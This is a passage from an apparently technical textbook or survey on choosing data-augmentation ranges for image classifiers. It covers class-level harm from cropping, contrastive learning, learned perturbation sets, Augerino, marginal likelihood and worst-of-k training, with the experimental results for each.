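Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, checked how much of the reported harm came from such labels. They also trained ResNet-50 with different crop limits, but scored the models on the test photographs twice, once with the original labels and once with a newer set. Human annotators had assembled the newer set from the suggestions of large vision models, and it can give a photograph several correct labels. For each class, the researchers subtracted the accuracy at the 8% limit from the highest accuracy at any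 limit.

Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. Under the newer labels only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. The 50 classes with the largest original losses fell by about 5 points on average under the old labels and by 1 point under the new ones. Barn spider, one of the most striking cases, actually did best with the most severe crops once the scoring accepted every correct answer. (Even the smaller losses may be slightly too high, because subtracting from the best of several settings can never show a gain and tends to pick up lucky results.)

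Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at which classes the models confused, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. About 16% of the confusions were between classes that mean practically the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Choosing between those is a bit like labelling a digit in the overlap between the 6s and 9s, and the crop limit merely pushed the model towards "sunglasses". Another 21% involved objects that often appear together. A crop of a graduation photo can keep the mortarboard and lose the gown but still have the label "academic gown", so the model learns to give that answer for a mortarboard alone, which is a real mistake.

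Just over half of the confusions were between similar but distinct things, such as a frying pan and a wok. The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow, which look alike in close-up. Both kinds would still be errors with better labels. Unequal class sizes may also contribute. Of the 104 classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected, which fits the example in which the model classified the overlapping images as 6s because 6s were more common.

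### Changing the class whose crops intrude

A severe crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". A model trained on such crops tends to predict "car" for photographs from the class "wheel", so severely cropping the car images lowers accuracy on the wheel class.

This explains why it didn't help to stop cropping only the classes that lost accuracy. When Balestriero and colleagues tried this, those classes declined as before. They suggested that cropping restrains the whole model, so exempting 1% to 5% of the classes hardly changes its effect. Kirichenko and colleagues reproduced the failure and offered the wheel mechanism as another explanation. They then looked for the classes whose false positives (other images mistakenly given that label) had grown most. For each of these classes, they chose the crop limit that minimised the sum of false positives and missed examples.

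| Smallest crop used in training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of the area for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes, 8% for the rest | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes with growing false positives, 8% for the rest | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Adjusting the intruding classes recovered nearly half of what a 60% limit would recover for the affected classes, while lowering the overall result by 0.1 points. When the affected classes were exempted instead, they lost almost 11 points. The example of the 6s and 9s suggests why. If the program stops rotating the 6s but still rotates the 9s by up to 120 degrees, the shape of a 6 tilted by 70 degrees appears in training only with the label "9", whereas before it appeared equally often with both labels. Similarly, exempting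 the wheels removes the close-ups labelled "wheel" and leaves the close-ups labelled "car".

If the program instead keeps rotating the 6s by up to 120 degrees and limits the 9s to 60, the overlap disappears and tilted 6s are no longer labelled "9". But a 9 tilted by 70 degrees now appears in the training data only with the label "6", so the error has moved to the 9s. That is why the researchers balanced false positives against missed examples. Methods that learn a separate range for each class face the same trade-off if they set each range without considering neighbouring classes.

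The table also shows that too narrow a range can reduce accuracy. A limit of 60% was better for the 50 affected classes, but it lowered accuracy on the other 950 from 78.0% to 75.5%, because most classes benefited from the more severe crops that it excluded.

### Other data sets and architectures

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the experiment on three smaller datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They cropped every training image to shorten its sides by a chosen percentage, enlarged the crop to the original size and tested on whole images.

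Cropping affected the classes of Fashion-MNIST very differently. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops shortened each side by 36%. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the sides were only 10% shorter, and was close to zero when they were 43% shorter. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy peaked at 76.4% with sides 10% shorter and levelled off at about 21% once the crops removed 70% of each side.

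Accuracy fell much earlier than it had on ImageNet, and Angelakis and Rass suggest the images and the cropping method as possible reasons. The cropping method probably matters a lot. The ImageNet experiments drew a new crop size each time, up to the whole photograph, so the network also trained on mild crops. In the newer experiments, every training image at a given setting had the same crop size. When the crops' sides were 70% shorter, objects appeared more than three times as large in training as in the test. The loss of accuracy therefore reflects both missing parts of the object and the mismatch in size, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

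The augmentation strength at which harm began depended on the architecture. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on coats began to drop rapidly at a strength of about 23% with ResNet-50 and about 30% with a Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches. For dresses, the figures were 40% and 47%. EfficientNetV2S, another convolutional network, began to fail on dresses earlier, at 30%. These comparisons rest on four runs per setting and one data set, but they are consistent with a statistical test by Balestriero and colleagues. At the 99% confidence level, 2.6% of ImageNet classes did not benefit from cropping with ResNet-50, compared with 0.7% with a vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

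Combining augmentations also shifts the best range. When Angelakis and Rass removed random left–right flips, the best crop setting for sandals moved from 36% to 40%, and most other thresholds rose too. A crop limit tuned without flips may therefore be slightly too severe once flips are added.

### Contrastive learning, where the range does all the grouping

In the experiments so far, labels told the model which images belong together. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The program makes two random copies of each image, called a positive pair, and trains the network to give them similar outputs. At the same time it pushes the outputs for other images away. If $f(x)$ is the output for one copy (a list of numbers scaled to length 1), $x^+$ is the other copy and $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ are copies of randomly chosen images, a common form of the loss is

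$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f(x) \cdot f(x^+)\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(f(x) \cdot f(x_i^-)\right)}.$$

The dot product measures similarity, so the loss falls as the outputs for the pair become more like each other and less like the outputs for other images. To see whether the outputs are useful, researchers usually freeze the network and train a linear classifier on them, this time with labels. This classifier's accuracy is called linear accuracy.

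The trained outputs often form clusters that match the classes, even though this loss does not directly reward similar outputs for two different cars. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, attribute this to *augmentation overlap*. Crops of two different cars can show nearly the same tyre. Training pulls the output for each car towards the output for the tyre, and so pulls the two cars' outputs towards each other.

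One theory describes the effect of the range with a graph that links two images when a transformation of one gives the same picture as a transformation of the other. Two images of cars that share no view can still be connected through a chain of other car images. If training brings every positive pair (two transformed versions of the same image) close together, all the images along a chain end up fairly close, and shorter chains put a tighter limit on how far apart they can be. In this theory, the range must therefore be wide enough to connect all the images of a class, but not so wide that it links images of different classes.

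In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues scatter the images of each class around a centre and use random noise as the augmentation. Links between classes become possible once the noise reaches half the distance between the two closest centres, just as the 6s and 9s met at half of 180 degrees. The lower limit on the noise depends on the amount of data, because more images leave smaller gaps to bridge, but extra data helps very little in high dimensions. Under their formula, doubling the number of images in 100 dimensions reduces the required noise by just over 1%.

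They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three ranges of crops. To estimate the links between images, they made 20 copies of each image in a random subset of the test set and linked two images if an already trained network gave very similar outputs for some of their copies.

| Share of the image that each crop keeps | Linear accuracy | Estimated links |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 25% | Most images have none |
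| 8% to 100% | 75% | 96.4% join images of the same class |
| 1% to 3% | 29% | 87.6% join images of different classes |

With the weakest crops, the network could match the two copies of an image without learning anything about its class. The most severe crops kept a patch only 3 to 6 pixels wide. With ten classes of equal size, random links would join different classes about 90% of the time, so the patches carried almost no information about which images belong together. That setting also never showed the network a whole image, which may have lowered the accuracy further.

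Too narrow a range did far more damage here than to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the mildest setting in the table of crop policies lowered the score by about two points. The tasks differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that labels identify two photographs as cars even if no crop of one resembles a crop of the other. In contrastive learning, the shared views have to supply that information.

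An engineer cannot determine when to stop widening the range by counting overlapping views. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a copy of one image was closer to a copy of a different image than to some copy of the same image. This frequency kept rising as the crops became more severe, while linear accuracy rose and then fell. A score that compared the frequency before and after training worked better. It uses no labels, but its correlation with linear accuracy was 0.95 across many augmentations on CIFAR-10.

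### Augmentation can hurt even when every label is right

All the harm from wide ranges so far involved copies that had lost their true label or come to resemble another class. Two theoretical results, which rely on quite different conditions, show that augmentation can do harm even when the labels are correct.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, study noiseless linear regression. We can fill in numbers for their example, which has three input features. Let the true rule be $y = x_1 + x_3$, and let the training set contain only $x = (0, 0, 1)$ with $y = 1$. A transformation that turns this input into $(1, 1, 0)$ preserves the label, because the correct output is still 1.

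Many sets of weights fit one example. The proof assumes that the learner chooses the weights that fit exactly and have the smallest sum of squares. Without augmentation, these are $(0, 0, 1)$. With the extra copy, the first two weights must also add up to 1, so the learner chooses $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. This moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

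Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in practice. Suppose the inputs vary independently around zero, with variances $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. The expected squared error is $\lambda_1$ without augmentation and $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/4$ with it, so augmentation increases the error whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. For $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added example is correct.

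The harm occurs only when the model has so much freedom that even the augmented data don't determine its weights. If we add a third example, $(1, -1, 0)$, whose correct output is also 1, only the true weights $(1, 0, 1)$ fit the data, and the error disappears. The transformation set was too small, and adding another label-preserving transformation fixed it. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that augmentation is safe if the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally, because choosing the smallest weights then gives each weight the same importance as the test error does.

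In their second example, the true function is a staircase, and a learner fits a smooth curve through a few points on it. Without augmentation, it finds a straight line that follows the staircase fairly well. Augmentation adds nearby points on the same steps. These points are correct, but fitting them forces the curve to be flat around each training point, which makes it bend far away from the staircase elsewhere.

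Neural networks have far more parameters than these examples, and it is hard to predict when the same thing will happen to them. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. In another network, adversarial training with a pixel perturbation bound of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. This drop in accuracy shrank as the number of labelled images grew. That fits the linear theory, in which enough data removes the harm, but it doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

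The second result concerns models that are too simple. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) study how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on natural data. The learner chooses from a fixed collection of rules, and augmentation improves the guarantee if one of those rules is right on all the natural images and all their transformed copies. For example, suppose there are 100 images with 12 rotated versions each, and the collection can label all 1,200 pictures in any way. The number of examples in the standard guarantee without augmentation then grows with 1,200, while the number in the guarantee with augmentation grows with 100, apart from logarithmic factors.

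Augmentation can do harm when some rule available to the learner is right on every natural image, but none is right on both the natural images and all their augmented copies. In one example, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and every natural photograph shows a bird in its usual surroundings. The transformation swaps land and water backgrounds, which leaves the species unchanged. The learner has only two rules, "water means water bird" and "water means land bird", and both use only the background.

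Without augmentation, one labelled photograph is enough to identify the right rule. With augmentation, every bird appears once on land and once on water, so each rule is wrong on exactly half of the training set, even though the copies are labelled correctly. The learner can no longer tell which rule is better, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of different photographs. A learner that knows which photographs are originals can still use them to choose between the rules.

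This harm exists only if the model will be used on images of birds in their usual surroundings. If it will also be used on images of ducks on grass, relying on the background is a mistake, and the failure of both rules on the augmented data is a useful warning that the model needs to use features of the bird itself. A large neural network can do that, so the example fits small models better, or a simple classifier on top of a frozen network that has discarded the relevant details.

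A narrower range could also help. Suppose a small model can learn to recognise cars tilted by up to 30 degrees but not cars that are upside down. No rule available to the model can correctly classify training images rotated by every angle, but it can learn one that works for rotations of up to 30 degrees. However, most of Shao and colleagues' guarantees for augmentation assume that the transformations form a group, so they don't cover a limited range of angles. They leave the theory for arbitrary sets of transformations as an open question.

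## Procedures for setting the range

Engineers can rarely tell from theory whether a range should be 15 degrees or 30, so they have to experiment. In the simplest experiment, people look at transformed images and write down what each one shows, which doesn't require a model.

### The label audit

An engineer picks 200 images, applies the largest transformations in a candidate range and asks people to label the results without seeing the originals or their labels. She widens the range and repeats the test until the share of images whose label has changed exceeds a limit she chose in advance, such as 2%.

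Suppose someone rotates 200 handwritten digits, 20 from each class, and at 45 degrees the labels of four change. People now read these four, all 7s with a short top bar, as 1s.

| Digits | Labels changed | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 7s | 4 of 20 | 20% | 5.7% to 43.7% |
| The other nine classes together | 0 of 180 | 0% | 0% to 2.0% |
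| 0s alone | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |

The total is exactly at the limit, but the true share could be 5%. If it were 4%, an audit of this size would find four changes or fewer about one time in ten. To bring the top of the interval below 2%, she would need 200 images with no changes.

The 7s clearly fail at 45 degrees. The 0s probably pass, but 20 images are far too few to confirm it. Confirming that one class is within the 2% limit takes at least 183 images with no changes, so ten classes take at least 1,830 images at each range. This is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an engineer would audit the classes she expects to be most fragile. An engineer who gives the 7s a narrower range also has to check the 1s, because class-specific ranges can move errors to a neighbouring class.

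People disagree with some labels even on untouched images, so the audit should include the same digits upright. If people also read two of the four 7s as 1s when upright, rotation caused only two of the changes. The audit should count unreadable images separately. They don't mark the end of the label-preserving radius as defined earlier, but training on them still pairs noise with a confident label. The audit should also cover transformation sizes within the range, because harm doesn't always grow with size. A capital N looks like a Z when turned by 90 degrees, but like an N again at 180 degrees.

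With six ranges, 200 images and three people per image, the audit takes 3,600 judgements, or five hours at five seconds each. It sets an upper limit on the range, but it doesn't show whether rotations within that limit occur in practice or whether training on them improves the model.

### Matching the variation in use

Some variation is easy to measure. If the users of an app hold their phones within 12 degrees of level for 99% of their photographs, a range of 12 degrees either way covers nearly all the tilt in the model's inputs. If the measured variation exceeds the audit's ceiling, some real inputs are ambiguous even to people, and no choice of range will remove that ambiguity.

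Fog and changes of lighting have no single number like an angle. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the transformation set from pairs of images, each consisting of an original $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$ of the same scene. They train a generator $g$ that takes the original and a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. The transformation set for $x$ is then

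$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \rho \,\},$$

so one number, the latent radius $\rho$, limits changes that nobody could write down as a formula.

The generator is the trained decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder takes both images of a pair and summarises their difference as a code, and the decoder rebuilds the altered image from the original and the code. A third network, the prior network, predicts from the original alone which codes are plausible. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes far from that prediction.

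Wong and Kolter set the radius $\rho$ using pairs held out of training. They measure how far each pair's code lies from the centre of the prediction, in standard deviations, and use the largest distance as $\rho$. In a worked example from Locus Lab, the research group behind the method, the codes for one frog photograph under 12 kinds of corruption lie at most 10.58 from the centre, and the group rounds this up to 11.

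A maximum depends heavily on unusual pairs. For the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, half of the codes lay within 3.9, but a quarter lay beyond 10.2. Wong and Kolter accept a large radius because, for defence against attacks, too large a set is usually better than one that omits real threats. An engineer worried about wrong labels has reason to prefer a percentile to the maximum.

The learned set should contain a close match for each real altered image, and random samples from it should resemble the real ones on average. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the mean squared error was 0.005 for the closest match and 0.029 for random samples. Both tests compare images only with other images, so neither would detect a changed label.

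A low average error also allows a few wildly wrong images. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. When $a = 100$, the spike reaches 100 but the average is at most 0.01. If the generator produces an unrecognisable image at some rare code, random augmentation will seldom use it, but adversarial training searches for the most damaging code and may well find it.

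The table gives CIFAR-10 results. The last column shows accuracy when a search picks the most damaging code within a latent radius of 3.9.

| Training data | Clean images | Three corruptions absent from training | Worst case, $\rho = 3.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 95.2% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
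| Most damaging samples from the learned set | 94.6% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

The worst-case column favours the last two models because the test used the generator they trained with. The unseen corruptions are a fairer comparison, and on those the learned set scored almost five points higher than the corrupted images it came from.

The learned set did less well on lighting. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the material of each part of a scene. Under ordinary changes of light, training directly on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.5% for training on random samples from the learned set. When a search picked the most damaging light, adversarial training on the learned set gave higher accuracy than training on the real photographs at all three radii they tried, with 39.4% against 38.0%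 at the smallest and 35.4% against 27.1% at the largest. A generator may add little to everyday accuracy when there are real photographs of every training scene under many lights.

The method also depends on how the pairs were collected. If nobody photographed the scenes at night, the pairs provide no basis for including darkness in the learned set.

### Searching on validation accuracy

When measurements are unavailable, engineers often try several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set (labelled images held out from training). Cubuk and colleagues automated this in 2018 with AutoAugment. A reinforcement learning algorithm proposes a policy (which transformations to use, how often and how strongly), a network trains with it, and the network's validation accuracy becomes the reward that guides the algorithm's next proposal.

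RandAugment replaces most of the policy search used in earlier methods with two settings, one magnitude shared by all transformations and the number of transformations applied to each image, so a small grid of trials is enough. The shared scale is convenient but arbitrary. With the standard ranges listed in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, half strength means a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 5 pixels and a shear of 0.15. A label audit could easily find that one of these preserves the labels and another doesn't.

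Müller and Hutter's TrivialAugment (2021) drops the search and applies one random transformation at a random strength to each image. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* compares it with DeepAA, a more recent method that searches by matching gradients. On CIFAR-100 with the standard ranges, TrivialAugment scored 79.9% and DeepAA 79.5% on the smaller of two networks. On the larger, TrivialAugment scored 83.4% and DeepAA 83.8%. The DeepAA search took 11 hours, more than five times as long as training. However, someone still has to set the range from which TrivialAugment draws its strengths.

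The same experiments show that validation accuracy may reveal little about those limits. They test both standard ranges and wide ones, which raise the limit on rotation from 30 degrees to 135 and extend most other transformations. One data set, SVHN, consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and at 135 degrees the 6s and 9s overlap heavily. Yet TrivialAugment scored 98.05% with the standard ranges and 98.07% with the wide ones, so a search that compared these scores would have chosen the wide ranges. Few training images had a misleading label, because the program rotates about one image in 14 and only a third of those rotations exceed 90 degrees, so about 2% of images turn that far.

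A clean validation set measures the total effect of augmentation on ordinary images, and that effect has at least two sources. Augmentation can teach the model a correct invariance, such as ignoring a slight tilt that some validation images also have. It can also regularise the model, much as weight decay does, and this can raise clean accuracy even when some transformed copies have the wrong label.

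The best setting for regularisation also depends on the rest of the training setup, such as whether the pipeline includes flips. A range chosen by search can therefore become wrong when the network, the amount of data or another augmentation changes, while the label-preserving radius stays the same.

The search may also choose a range too narrow for real use. If every validation photograph is level, recognising tilted objects does not raise a model's validation score. Adding tilted images to the validation set helps if people have checked their labels. Chance can also affect the choice of range. With 5,000 validation images and 96.5% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.26 percentage points, similar to many of the gaps between rival methods on CIFAR-10.

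### Augerino and a range for each class

Searching for the range requires training many models. Treating the range as one more parameter and adjusting it by gradient descent would take less computation, but the training loss alone would usually shrink it to zero, because unaltered images are easiest to fit. To counter this, Augerino, which Benton and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a reward for a wide range. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (Mahan, Kvinge and Doster, 2021) describes and extends the method. For rotations of up to $r$ in either direction, one training step goes as follows.

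1. Draw a random number $u$ between −1 and 1 and rotate the image by $r u$.
2. Compute the loss on the rotated image with the original label.
3. Subtract the reward $\lambda r^2$, where $\lambda$ is a constant chosen by hand.
4. Adjust both the network's weights and $r$ to reduce the result.

Writing the angle as $r u$ lets the program compute how the loss would change if $r$ were slightly larger. After training, the model averages its outputs over several randomly rotated copies of each test image.

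The penalty formula for small rotations helps explain what determines $r$. If the output changes by $s$ per degree, a range of $r$ degrees adds about $s^2 r^2 / 3$ to the squared error. The reward for a wider range is $\lambda r^2$, so the range shrinks towards zero if $s^2/3$ is greater than $\lambda$ and grows if it is smaller. Growth stops only where the loss starts to rise faster than $r^2$, for instance where rotated images of different classes start to look alike.

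Augerino may still learn too wide a range. Mahan and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by random angles, up to 180 degrees for most classes but only up to 45 degrees for 6s and 9s. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and angles in radians, Augerino learned a range of 2.08, or about 119 degrees. The reward for widening the range from 45 to 119 degrees is about 0.19. The other digits already appeared at every angle, so further rotation did not increase their loss. If we treat a 9 as an exactly inverted 6, the extra confusion between those two classes adds only about 0.10 to the average loss. The wide range therefore lowers the total that Augerino minimises, even though it makes 6s and 9s harder to tell apart.

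Mahan and colleagues give each class its own range and divide the reward by the number of classes. Widening the ranges of only the 6s and 9s then adds about 0.04 to the reward, which no longer offsets the penalty. Their model learned a range of roughly 45 degrees for these two digits and wider ranges for the others. Since the training images were already tilted by up to 45 degrees, another 45 brings them to 90, exactly the angle at which 6s and 9s begin to overlap. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model recovered the range in the data or found the angle of overlap.

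Because a test image has no label, the network first classifies the unaltered image and then uses the range for the predicted class. A wrong first prediction therefore selects the wrong range. Accuracy improved in only one of four experiments.

| Data | Augerino, one range | One range per class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6s and 9s tilted by up to 45 degrees, other digits by up to 180 | 96.9% | 97.5% |
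| MNIST, tilts of up to 30, 45 or 60 degrees depending on the class, 0s upright | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness altered in half of the classes | 77.3% | 73.4% |
| Ten unmodified CIFAR-100 classes | 77.6% | 72.5% |

The learned ranges are still useful for describing the data. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Augerino learned a range of about 9 degrees for all ten classes. The class-specific model generally learned wider ranges for objects the researchers expected to appear at any angle, and it recognised crabs better at every orientation they tested. It learned little rotation for clocks, which surprised the researchers until they found that many pictures showed clock towers.

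A range set for a whole class can still be too coarse. Mahan and colleagues point out that dog breeds may tolerate different changes of colour although they share the label "dog". *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* trains a module that chooses the transformation parameters for each input. If a photograph has a bird at its left edge, such a module could in principle keep the crops on that side.

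### Marginal likelihood

Augerino's reward is arbitrary, since nothing in the data fixes $\lambda$. Bayesian model selection offers a principled replacement. It scores a range by the probability that the model gives to the training labels before it has learned anything, averaged over all possible weights $w$:

$$p(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, r) = \int p(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, w, r)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

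The marginal likelihood is higher for an invariant model than for a flexible one when the labels agree with the invariance. Suppose that the training set shows ten objects, each upright and tilted, and that every label is "yes" or "no". Before training, a flexible model treats all 20 labels as independent and gives each of the $2^{20}$ possible labellings the same probability. An invariant model must give both pictures of an object the same label, so it spreads its probability evenly over only $2^{10}$ labellings. If the labels agree within every pair, both models can fit the data perfectly, so training loss can't distinguish them, but the invariant model gives the true labels a probability 1,024 times higher. If even one pair disagrees, the invariant model gives the true labels zero probability.

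Van der Wilk and colleagues (2018) used this score for Gaussian processes, where the integral is easier to handle. The integral is intractable for neural networks, so Immer and colleagues (2022) use a Laplace approximation, which estimates it from how well the current weights fit the labels and how sharply the fit worsens around them. Of two equally accurate solutions, the one less sensitive to small changes in its weights scores higher. The approximation is differentiable, so training can adjust the range by gradient descent without a validation set.

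This method takes more computation, and its score depends on the assumed prior $p(w)$ and on the quality of the approximation. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* reports that Immer and colleagues used 31 transformed copies of each training image, whereas it used one copy on the same test problems. The score can also reflect only the contradictions found in the training set. If the set has 6s but no 9s, rotating the 6s by any angle contradicts no label. Augerino has the same weakness.

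### Invariance as a constraint

*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* leaves the range to the engineer and learns how much weight the transformed images should have. It minimises the loss on the original images, on condition that the worst-case risk stays below a level $c$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) \le c.$$

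Finding the worst transformation of every image would be slow, so the program samples ones that tend to have a high loss. It draws a random transformation, then proposes another and compares their losses. A proposal with a higher loss always replaces the current one, and a proposal with half the loss replaces it half the time. Two such steps per image were enough in the experiments.

A multiplier $\gamma$, which starts at zero, sets the weight of the transformed images. After each batch the program updates it by

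$$\gamma \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \gamma + 0.001 \, (\text{loss on transformed images} - c)\right).$$

With $c = 0.8$ and a loss of 1.3 on the transformed images, $\gamma$ rises by 0.0005 per batch and would reach 0.5 after 1,000 batches. The transformed images would then have a third of the total weight, since their share is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. Once the loss falls below 0.8, $\gamma$ declines and weight shifts back towards the original images. For most values of $c$, the multiplier $\gamma$ did rise and then fall.

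With the wide ranges, the larger network reached 84.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.1% for TrivialAugment and 83.1% for DeepAA. On SVHN, the wide ranges did no better than TrivialAugment. The gain over TrivialAugment was larger when data was scarce. With 2.5% of the training images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 37.9%, against 34.7%.

Keeping the original images in the mixture matters more when transformations are extreme. One experiment trained a smaller network on CIFAR-100 with every transformation fixed at the maximum strength in the wide range. Accuracy fell from 78.4% without augmentation to 75.2%, but rose to 80.0% when the original images had half of the weight.

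The final multiplier shows how hard the condition was to meet. In one experiment, the researchers built versions of MNIST with known variation and required low loss under rotations, shifts and changes of scale, each with its own multiplier. On randomly shifted digits, a simple network ended with multipliers of 0.29 for shifts, 3.2 for rotations and 4.2 for scale. Halving $c$ where a multiplier was zero and doubling it where one was large improved accuracy in all nine reported cases, for example from 76.1% to 83.9% on fully rotated pictures of clothing.

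A low multiplier still doesn't establish that the range is right. On digits rotated only partway round, the multiplier for rotations of up to 180 degrees was 0.004. A model that guesses between 6 and 9 at every angle has a loss of about 0.69 on those digits, but they make up only a fifth of the data, so the average loss rises by 0.14 and can easily stay within the experiment's limit of $c = 0.6$.

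Choosing $c$ also brings back the problems of using validation accuracy. For the main experiments, the researchers compared eight levels by three-fold cross-validation, which takes 24 training runs. Each pass through the data took 32.5 seconds, compared with 12.6 for TrivialAugment.

### Costs and blind spots

The audit is the only procedure in which people check the transformed images directly, so its result can serve as an upper limit on the range the other procedures suggest.

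| Procedure | What it optimises or measures | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label audit | Share of labels that people change | Hours of human judgement, many images per class | Whether the variation occurs in use, and whether training on it helps |
| Measured variation | Coverage of the changes seen in use | Representative data from real use | Rare conditions, and changes that also alter the label |
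| Learned perturbation set | Reconstruction of real altered images | Paired images and a generator | Conditions absent from the pairs, and generated images with a different label |
| AutoAugment, RandAugment | Accuracy on validation images | Many training runs, fewer for RandAugment | The difference between regularisation and correct invariance |
| TrivialAugment | Nothing, since it draws strengths at random | Almost none beyond ordinary training | Whether the preset limits suit the task |
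| Augerino, with one range or one per class | Training loss minus a reward for width | One training run per value of $\lambda$, and several copies of each test image | Label changes that cost less than the reward |
| Marginal likelihood | Probability of the training labels, averaged over weights | Curvature estimates and many copies per image | Contradictions absent from the training set, and errors in the approximation |
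| Invariance-constrained learning | Clean loss, with a limit on the loss under transformation | About 2.5 times the training time, plus a search for $c$ | Wrong labels in a few classes, because the limit applies to an average |

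## Training for the stated invariance

Two classifiers can have the same average accuracy over random rotations and shifts but very different worst-case accuracy. Suppose the first misclassifies every photograph in a test set, but only at 2% of the allowed rotations and shifts. Its average accuracy is 98%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because a thorough search finds an error for every photograph. If the second misclassifies 2% of the photographs at every rotation and shift and never errs on the rest, its average and worst-case accuracy are both 98%.

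Rare errors like those of the first classifier are hard to find by chance. Ten random draws find one on a given photograph only 18% of the time, since $0.98^{10}$ is about 0.82. It takes 35 draws to have an even chance of finding one, and 149 to have a 95% chance. Training has the same difficulty, because a program that draws one random transformation per photograph on each pass through the data will draw one that causes an error on a given photograph only about once in 50 passes.

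### Random draws and the worst of k

Ordinary augmentation, with its one random draw per image, costs almost nothing extra. Worst-of-$k$ training draws $k$ transformations of each image, runs the model on all of them and updates it only on the one with the highest loss. The quantity it lowers is

$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{g_1, \dots, g_k \sim Q} \left[ \max_{i \le k} L(\theta, g_i x, y) \right].$$

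When $k = 1$, $R_k$ is the augmented risk. As $k$ grows, it approaches the worst-case risk, provided that $Q$ assigns positive probability to every part of the transformation set. For the parrot with a loss of 0.1 at nine angles out of ten and 4.1 at the tenth, $R_k$ is 0.5 for one draw, 2.7 for ten and almost 4.1 for fifty.

Ten draws per image require ten forward passes (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient), while ordinary training requires one of each. Engstrom and colleagues put the total training time at roughly six times the usual.

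### Rotations and shifts on three data sets

In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained some models on the same range as the test, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10%, and others on a wider range of up to 40 degrees and about 13%. In the table, "random" is accuracy under one random transformation per image, and "grid" is accuracy under the search of 775 combinations per image.

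| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random draws, test range | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Random draws, wider range | 88.8% | 91.2% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
| Worst of 10, test range | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
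| Worst of 10, wider range | 91.0% | 92.1% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 50.2% |

On CIFAR-10, training on randomly drawn transformations almost removed the harm from random transformations, but for many images that the model classified correctly when unaltered, a search could still find a transformation that caused an error. On ImageNet, training on random draws lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised worst-case accuracy by less than two. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet worst-case accuracy by 21 points and kept the clean accuracy. On MNIST, random draws were nearly enough, raising grid accuracy from 26% to 96%, and worst-of-10 training added less than two points.

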